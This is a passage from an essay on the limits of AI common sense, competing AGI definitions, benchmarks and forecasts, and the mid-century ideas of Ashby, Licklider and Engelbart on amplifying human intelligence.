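The right instructions can fix the error, at least for a while. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of six conditions. With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. Details about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised its score only to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action raised it to 85%. These instructions added no facts about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

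But the remedy was unreliable in longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model was right 100 times out of 100 with the same framework alone. When the framework was one part of the long instructions typical of a commercial product, the score fell to between 0% and 30%. A company that tests a model without the product's full instructions could therefore see perfect results and still ship a product that fails.

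The famous question is no longer a useful test for new models. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means*, says that models have learned the answer because the question is all over Reddit. Her colleague Chris Hay adds that the models that failed were typically small or had extended reasoning switched off. His account fits many of Opper's results, but some reasoning models failed too.

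### BrainBench

New variants of a question are a better test than the original. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. In one, a customer returning a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive. In another, someone whose internet is down asks whether to google the solution or phone the provider.

Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and its much newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. The eight models' average accuracy was lowest, at 40%, on questions like the car wash one and on questions about what someone can see from a given position, and highest, at 95%, on questions about exponential growth, which many people find hard.

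Claude Opus 4.6 was right all ten times in Opper's test and scored 73% on Tang's five questions of the same type. So it hadn't simply memorised one answer, but its grasp of the principle was less secure than its perfect score on Opper's test suggests.

Tang writes that any human would get these questions right within seconds, but did not test any people. Opper's survey gives reason to doubt the claim. Some of the official answers are also debatable. One question asks how to get to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repairs, and the official answer is to sail. A sensible owner might walk there and ask for a mechanic first, since a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail. The 100 questions include three that no model ever answered correctly. Tang regards these as blind spots that all the models share, but without human answers we can't rule out that the questions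 are faulty.

The breakdown by category is also less reliable than it looks. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the results table includes only 300 answers per model, which is three runs. That leaves 15 answers per model in each category. GPT-5.4 scored nearly 27 points lower on simple physics questions with extended reasoning, a difference of four answers.

### Stories about ornaments and microwaves

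*INTUIT*, a University of Cambridge study by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tested people as well as models, with questions designed to limit contamination. Experts wrote 24 story templates by hand, and software filled in names, objects and other details to produce 5,760 new versions. Each template contains a detail that can be switched. In one story, a character either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it, and the reader has to predict what happens. Everything else stays the same, including the answer options, so a model has to notice that detail and draw the right inference from it.

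One study compared 147 people with four OpenAI models that are now old. When a story required one inference, people did better than every model, though GPT-4o was only about 3 points behind. When it required two, such as whether an ornament breaks and whether its owner gets upset, people found the stories much harder, and GPT-4o did about as well as they did. Compared with people, the models were weakest on what objects are for and what characters intend, and did relatively well on feelings. Spelling mistakes lowered the models' scores, but no people read the misspelled versions, so we don't know how much of that weakness is specific to machines.

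These results show only a modest gap in common sense between people and machines, and the gap depends on the kind of inference. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

The gap is larger when researchers ask a model to identify the reason for its answer. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) used 356 five-sentence stories in Italian, two-thirds of them physically impossible or absurd. In one of these, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on, and the water gets cold. The model must judge whether each story is plausible and, if it isn't, find the sentences that conflict and then name the physical property involved, which in this example is temperature.

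Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, judged 87.6% of the stories correctly. It found the conflict in 65.3% of the implausible ones but got all three steps right in only 36.4%. In Basque, for which there is far less training text, the last figure fell to 26.8%. The physical facts are the same in any language, so the drop suggests either that the model's physical knowledge is tied to language it has seen often or that it reads Basque less well, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Llama-3.1-70B is an older model, so its scores don't show how well the best systems of 2026 would do.

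### Explanations, and evidence from images and robots

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on such mistakes and proposed explanations for them. One explanation is that models learn by predicting the next word, which rewards them for continuing familiar patterns. In most texts, someone who has 50 metres to go should walk. A model has to suppress that pattern to answer the car wash question correctly, and studies have found that models are weak at suppressing habitual responses. Models also often fail to combine two facts even when they can use each one separately.

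Mitchell also considered another explanation, that models have no bodies and learn about weight and breakage only from text. This may well contribute, but it can't set a firm limit on text-based test scores, since scores on SimpleBench have doubled.

A lack of physical experience fits the evidence from images and robots better. Song and colleagues describe models that miss obvious oddities in pictures or miscount overlapping objects, often because they answer from what such scenes usually contain instead of what is in the picture. Models that plan for robots propose physically impossible actions, misjudge distances in three dimensions, and change their plans when someone rewords the request. These errors are more worrying for a delivery drone than a wrong answer about a car wash.

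The survey collects failures by design, so it shows that these failures exist but not how common they are. Most of the experiments it covers date from 2025 or earlier. On tests of whether models can infer what story characters believe, for instance, the survey reports that early models largely failed, while later ones solved many of the standard problems but still made errors when researchers changed the problems slightly.

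### Whether a right answer shows understanding

Sonar's argument about calories shows that a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and the Italian stories show that it can do so without being able to identify a reason. Sceptics take this as evidence that the models don't understand. But people are also poor at explaining their own common sense, as Hubert Dreyfus emphasised when he argued against hand-written rules, so it would be unfair to demand explanations only from machines.

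A fairer standard is whether a system can use the same knowledge in different tasks. Kocijan and colleagues point out that knowing a large object won't fit in a small container helps a person follow a story, pack a van, or program a robot that loads boxes. Someone who could use that knowledge only to work out pronouns would not really have grasped it. By this standard, the best models of early 2026 understood a good deal, but unreliably. Claude Opus 4.6 could apply the idea behind the car wash problem to most but not all of Tang's new cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to apply it when the instructions got longer.

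An engineer can leave the philosophical question open but needs to know whether a drone will behave sensibly in situations that differ from those in the test. A high score on familiar questions is weak evidence that it will, however the model works internally.

### Small error rates over a long job

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a job requires many judgements in a row. Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's drone deliveries for a morning and has to make 20 common-sense judgements, such as whether to wait until a wedding party has left the landing pad. If it gets each one right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through the morning without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It would make at least one mistake on nearly two mornings out of three. To have 95% of mornings free of errors, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each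 judgement.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In Tang's test, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning gave the right answer 80.3% of the time. If each answer had independently had an 80.3% chance of being right, the model would have answered about 52% of the questions correctly in all three runs. It did so for 74%, so its errors were concentrated on particular questions. A drone system with errors of this kind would have more mornings without errors than the simple calculation predicts, but it would fail repeatedly in certain situations, and asking it again would seldom help.

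The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the system or the human dispatcher catches four out of five errors before they do any harm, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 1%, and about 82% of mornings go well. People get through the day in much the same way, by noticing and correcting their lapses. Song and colleagues report that language models that plan for robots step by step often have no way to notice an earlier mistake, and that feedback reduces their errors considerably.

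The scores on these tests can't be substituted for the 95% figure. Test writers choose questions that models tend to get wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary work. Human scores are a poor guide to everyday judgement for the same reason. If the nine people who took SimpleBench got only 83.7% of their everyday judgements right, they would get 20 in a row right about 3% of the time, and would often fail at routine tasks such as getting to work.

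## How far current systems are from general intelligence

Common sense is only one part of general intelligence, so a forecast about AGI also depends on memory, perception, reasoning and the ability to learn. In 2026, some well-informed people said AGI was decades away, others said it was two or three years away, and others said it was already here.

### Far off

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, judges machines by what they can do in the physical world. When Elon Musk posted in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions (level 5 self-driving), while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports the exchange, including LeCun's remark that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. Two months earlier, in Alliancy's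 *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he had called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

The evidence on robots supports LeCun. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in one software simulation but at only 12% of real household tasks. Driving is a weaker example for him, because Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week by 2025, although mostly in good weather and with people off-site who could take over. The 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive also leave out seventeen years of watching how people and objects move, though LeCun could reply that this is the knowledge machines lack.

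Gary Marcus also disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was AGI, Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported in September 2026. He holds that language models match patterns without a stable picture of the world. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses him of changing his standard for AGI. It complains that he helped write a scored definition, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. But the best published score on that definition is 57%, for an older model, so Marcus could deny that Astra has passed without changing definitions.

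Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the thinking behind a model's success. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves. Protecting Venice from the sea is not well structured, because someone first has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or cut carbon emissions. Roitblat argues that AI succeeds at problems like this only after a person has turned them into well-structured ones. People also choose the training data, the layers of the network, the way numbers represent words, the training task and the prompt. On his list, the machine only adjusts its parameters. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

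Roitblat's example of what machines lack is a puzzle in which two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person with the right insight notices that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work, and the same reasoning applies to a board of any size. Roitblat wrote that current models can repeat insights found in their training text but cannot solve insight problems that nobody has solved before.

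That prediction now looks doubtful. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished independent technical checks by 27 November and that the main ones all succeeded, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet declared the problem solved. Unless Alpöge supplied every important idea himself, a machine contributed to an insight that was not in its training data.

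Roitblat's point about the division of labour has held up better. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an enthusiastic account of that month's results, still says that people set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the output. But his list understates the machine's contribution, because almost everything a model can do is in the parameters it adjusts. One could equally say that a child only adjusts the connections in her brain, while evolution, parents and teachers provide the rest.

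### Near

Leaders of the big labs mostly expect AGI within a few years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that it might be five to ten years away. He later moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026.

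Hassabis agrees with much of the sceptics' criticism of current systems. He says that models still can't learn continuously from experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic logical errors even though they can solve difficult mathematics problems. Unlike LeCun, he expects researchers to fix these problems soon. His company has a commercial interest in others sharing that expectation, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. But he also sees unpublished results that outside forecasters don't.

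### Already here

In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four are from philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California, San Diego. They assume that people have general intelligence and ask what a fair comparison would then require of a machine. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

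As evidence, they cite a Turing test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped prove, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. They complain that after each success, sceptics switch to predicting failure at tasks just beyond what machines can currently do.

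A list of successes can't show how serious the failures are, though it is reasonable to ask for a fair comparison, since nobody expects one person to be good at everything. The Olympiad gold medal dates from 2025. In Stanford HAI's data from the same year, the best model read an analogue clock correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The Turing test rewards deception, as Levesque and colleagues objected.

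Some of the weaknesses that sceptics cited have since shrunk. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written before the autumn 2026 models, listed novel research among the important skills at which human experts were still better. The mathematical results from November make that harder to defend, at least in that field.

Industry figures have made the same claim with less argument. After Astra's release in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

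### A scored definition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply both in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper's thirty-odd authors include Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and many narrower ones.

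The definition has ten domains worth 10 points each, so 100 means AGI. The example tasks below come from the paper.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
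| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
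| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as you can in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, 4 points are for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. An examiner chooses the best tests available for each ability and grades the answers, rather than using a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train on the questions, but it also makes the totals less exact than they look, because two examiners could give the same model different totals.

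Common sense counts for only 2 of the 100 points in the scored definition, and GPT-4 received both. Yet the later GPT-4o answered well under half of the questions in Tang's BrainBench correctly. The most likely explanation is that the scored definition tests whether a model has everyday knowledge, while BrainBench tests whether it applies that knowledge when a question's wording suggests a different answer. A high total score would therefore not resolve systems engineers' concern about common sense.

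GPT-5's most striking result is its score of zero for storing new memories. Its parameters don't change while people use it, so it can't learn from a conversation as a colleague would. Developers work around this by giving the model a long record of past exchanges to read or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long records take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention and fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. If a hospital dispatcher tells her software that crosswinds behind one clinic are worse than forecast, a saved note will help. After a year there may be thousands of notes, some out of date, and the software has to find the right one each time.

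The total of 57% is weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would score. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still took its scores from the 2025 table. Newer models would probably score higher on reasoning. It is less clear whether they would score above zero on lasting memory, because Hassabis still names continuous learning and memory as unsolved.

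### What an average can hide

Two systems with the same total score can have different abilities. If one system scores 90% in all ten domains and another scores 100% in nine but 0% in long-term memory storage, both average 90%. But only the first could take over a job that involves getting to know patients, colleagues or equipment over several months. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

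Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a total that drops when the profile is uneven. He uses a family of averages with a setting, *p*:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives weak scores more influence. Suppose Boris's memory improves to 10%. His ordinary average is then 91%, his geometric mean 79% and his harmonic mean 53%. Alma gets 90% on all three.

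Fourati averages the results over all settings from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in the version of the scores he used, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. These figures depend heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. Both the formula and the table show that GPT-5 has a severe weakness, but the formula doesn't determine how much that weakness should count.

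He also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of visual puzzles. The match was probably a coincidence. The blogger ddxgz notes that by spring 2026 newer models had nearly reached the maximum score on that test, even though Hassabis still listed memory as an unsolved problem.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) adds that two systems with the same average score may fail on different kinds of task. One may fail only on the hardest tasks, while the other fails on trivial ones. An engineer can plan around the first system much more easily because she can guess which tasks not to give it.

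### Human tests as a yardstick

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary usually reasons well, so a vocabulary test gives a rough estimate of reasoning ability. Roitblat argues that this inference fails for machines, because a model's developers determine its vocabulary and its training text may contain the tests. Twenty hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, by 115 points, and a model has had far more practice.

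He goes further and says that no test score can show that a system used general intelligence, because some other method might have produced the same answers. This is strictly true, but researchers can make memorisation an unlikely explanation by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Hendrycks and colleagues also test each ability separately and don't infer memory from vocabulary, so his objection is weaker against them than against anyone who gives a chatbot a single IQ test.

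Their definition still leaves much to judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the choices the theory doesn't settle, including how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each domain should count and what memory aids to allow. Allowing saved notes, for example, could raise GPT-5's memory score from zero to a respectable level. The theory also covers touch, smell and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind and not the body. A machine could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

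*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the literature on human testing. That literature might make them more cautious, because human tests have problems too. Fletcher and Vu Khan recall that early IQ tests favoured certain kinds of knowledge and that people used the results for political ends. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different list of human abilities to test, so there isn't yet an agreed human standard.

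### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so measuring it requires a test on which stored knowledge is little help. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small game-like environments, some public and some secret. The player gets a screen of coloured shapes and a few possible actions, but no instructions, and has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then reach it, which people can do in every environment.

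When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised figures in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two newer models scored lower that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on 3 September.

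Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out the actions it chooses. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses an adapter to keep its reasoning state from one request to the next, so it could use its earlier reasoning as well as the record of its earlier moves. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one better indicates what an engineer could get out of Astra with OpenAI's own tools.

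Even the lower score undermines the claim that models can only do what they have practised. According to AGI Society, Astra also used fewer actions than ARC Prize's median human, which matters because Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on efficiency. Roitblat suggested that people could beat an earlier ARC test by labelling every possible pattern in advance, but this is a much less plausible explanation for success in interactive games that the developers have never seen.

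The result still doesn't fully satisfy Chollet's definition, which also takes into account what a system knew beforehand. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of data. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after the public examples came out in March. That would help explain the rapid rise, and keeping the test games secret offers little protection against such training. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test lasting memory, since the player can forget everything once a game is over.

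### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

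METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours. Estimates of how long the horizon has taken to double since 2024 range from about three months to a little over four. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic projected that, if the trend continued, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

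A 50% chance of success is too low for most engineering work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, and its 50% horizon is 16 hours. Its odds are 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 4-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task can take only about 10 minutes. Real agents may not follow this rule exactly, but it shows how an agent that can do two days' work half the time may still be too unreliable to trust with an hour's work.

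The 80% horizon has been growing quickly too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put its doubling time at 4.2 months. If that continues, unreliability at any given task length will be temporary. Humans also make mistakes on such tests. Stanford HAI reports that agents fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, but the best agent scored 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, which was within 6 points of the human score.

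METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it often fails. Once it completes nearly all the available tasks, the estimate depends on the few longest ones. If there were only five of these, one lucky success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The figure of "at least 16 hours" therefore shows that Mythos Preview exceeded what the test can reliably measure, but not by how much. It is also weak evidence about work such as nursing, where the goals are less clear and much of the skill is physical.

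### Forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which researchers checked and revised. The review draws on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Newer forecasts come from the website Metaculus and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel of AI experts and on superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction.

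| Who forecast, and when | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, with robotic skills | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
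| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. A system could be better than most people at most cognitive tasks, which would satisfy DeepMind's definition, long before it beat the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation. The panel's middle estimate of 2050 also applies only if most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100, and its median member put the chance of that at 80%. This implies a rough chance of 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), so without the condition the panel's even-odds date would be later.

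Definitions can't fully explain why forecasts differ. The researchers in the 2023 survey put full automation 69 years after machines outperform people at every task. Some delay makes sense, because employers have to adopt the machines and people may prefer human teachers or priests, but seven decades is hard to believe. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same event can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. They also find that people with similar training, the same data and the same definition often reach very different conclusions.

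None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. Hardly any past AGI forecasts can be checked for accuracy, and the experts were surveyed before Astra and the November mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Hassabis cut several years from his estimate in less than a year, so his current date may change too. A planner would be unwise to rule out AGI before 2030 or to count on it.

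### What divides the three positions

Chen and colleagues count a system as generally intelligent if it has roughly the competence of an ordinary human, and they have a good case that the best models meet that standard. The expert panel's standard is far higher. SEBoK claims that human-level intelligence is far from reachable, without defining the term. That now seems wrong for many kinds of reasoning done on a computer, though it still seems right for housework.

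People also disagree about how much reliability should count. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would impress someone who judges a model by its best work, but Marcus looks at how often it fails at easy tasks, as anyone certifying a hospital drone must. Models completing longer realistic tasks 80% or 99% of the time would be evidence against his view, but another record for task length at a 50% success rate would not.

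Hassabis and Hendrycks both think current systems lack lasting learning, so the issue divides the laboratories from the sceptics less than one might expect. They disagree mainly about whether it is a component that researchers will soon add, and both disagree with those who think workarounds such as saved notes are good enough. One could test whether saved notes are good enough by giving a system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for three months and comparing how much each improves.

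Today's systems are furthest from meeting LeCun's standard, physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it from their definition of AGI, and the expert panel leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. Whether it belongs in the definition depends on what the forecast is for. For example, physical skill matters to a hospital that wants a robot to change the sheets, but not if the hospital only wants help with paperwork.

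## The case for amplifying human intelligence

Engineers have to decide what to build without knowing when AGI will arrive. Those who favour amplification draw on ideas from the 1950s and early 1960s, when W. Ross Ashby, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart each described how machines might extend a person's intellect. The three differed over how much of the thinking the person should keep.

### Ashby's amplifier

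Ashby, a British psychiatrist, meant the word "amplifier" literally. An amplifier turns a little of something into a lot by drawing on a reservoir. When a crane driver moves a lever, burning coal or oil supplies the power to lift the load. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) argued that intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because solving a problem largely means selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, so a choice between two takes one bit.

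Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, gives the example of a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to phone Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. In another example, someone who keeps a water bath at a steady temperature by hand has to raise or lower the heat 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat replaces about 36 times that much selection in a year.

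Ashby wanted to use this method on problems too hard for anyone to solve. He noted that a workman with machinery commands about 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and that the same increase in intelligence would give a person an IQ of a million. To improve an economy, people would state the conditions it must meet, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine would then try arrangements until it found one that met every condition. Ashby had already built a small device called the homeostat, which searched a store of about 300,000 random settings until its four needles stayed at the centre.

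Ashby saw that such a search might never end. An economy with 1,000 adjustable quantities, each with 100 possible values, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to test. But if each quantity can be set separately, there are only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 values to test, which takes just over a day at one per second. He thought real economies would often split into parts this way, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

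Ashby's amplifier is closer to what engineers now call replication, because people state the goal and the machine does the rest by itself. People contribute only a few bits of information, so those bits have to cover everything that matters. His three conditions leave out freedom, which any human reader would take for granted, so the machine could meet them by conscripting the unemployed and imposing a permanent curfew.

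### Licklider's working day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) wanted a closer partnership between people and computers, modeled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food.

In the spring and summer of 1957, J. C. R. Licklider kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they required.

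If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the same thinking would have taken 15% of the time, and Licklider could have done nearly seven times as much. If it had cut the preparation by 90%, he could have done about four times as much. These estimates assume that he learned nothing from the clerical work, although people often notice something odd in their data while plotting it. They also rest only on Licklider's record of his own work, which he admitted was an inadequate sample.

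He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. People would also handle very unlikely situations, because the combined probability of all such situations is often too large to ignore. The makers of a hospital drone worry about the same kind of situations, such as encounters with kite strings and wedding parties.

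Licklider distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed for full automation but fallen short. The people who remain in such systems do whatever the designers couldn't automate, and they help the machine more than it helps them. A dispatcher whose only job is to reset the software when it freezes is in this position, even if the system is marketed as augmented intelligence.

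Licklider didn't expect the human-computer partnership to last forever. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

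*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, traces the idea of the machine as a colleague to Licklider and reports that deep learning may be the first technology able to make such a machine. Deep learning also puts his division of labour in doubt, because a machine that can discuss a hypothesis like a colleague can probably also propose one.

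### Engelbart's trained person

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) treated the person as one part of a larger system. He named it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Artifacts are physical tools, from pencils to computers, and methodology means procedures and strategies. Engelbart called improving this system a "system-engineering" problem because changing one part alters what the other parts can do.

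Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that would retype a line from an old draft when the user ran a stylus over it. A writer who can rearrange text easily can put ideas down in any order, follow more complicated trains of thought and keep files that would otherwise be too much trouble, and each new habit makes others possible. His team also tried making writing harder by tying a pencil to a brick. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and their arms got tired. He suggested that if pencils had always been like that, few people would have written out long arguments, and commerce and government would have kept quite different records.

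Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, tools, methods and training, and did not claim to raise anyone's native intelligence. A dispatcher who makes excellent decisions with good software may therefore be no better than a beginner when the software fails.

He also described an "executive" process, which decides what skills to use and in what order. This suggests that we can tell amplification from replication by who controls that process. The dispatcher keeps control if she decides what to ask the software and what to do with its answers, but loses it if the software decides when to consult her, even if she is as busy as before.

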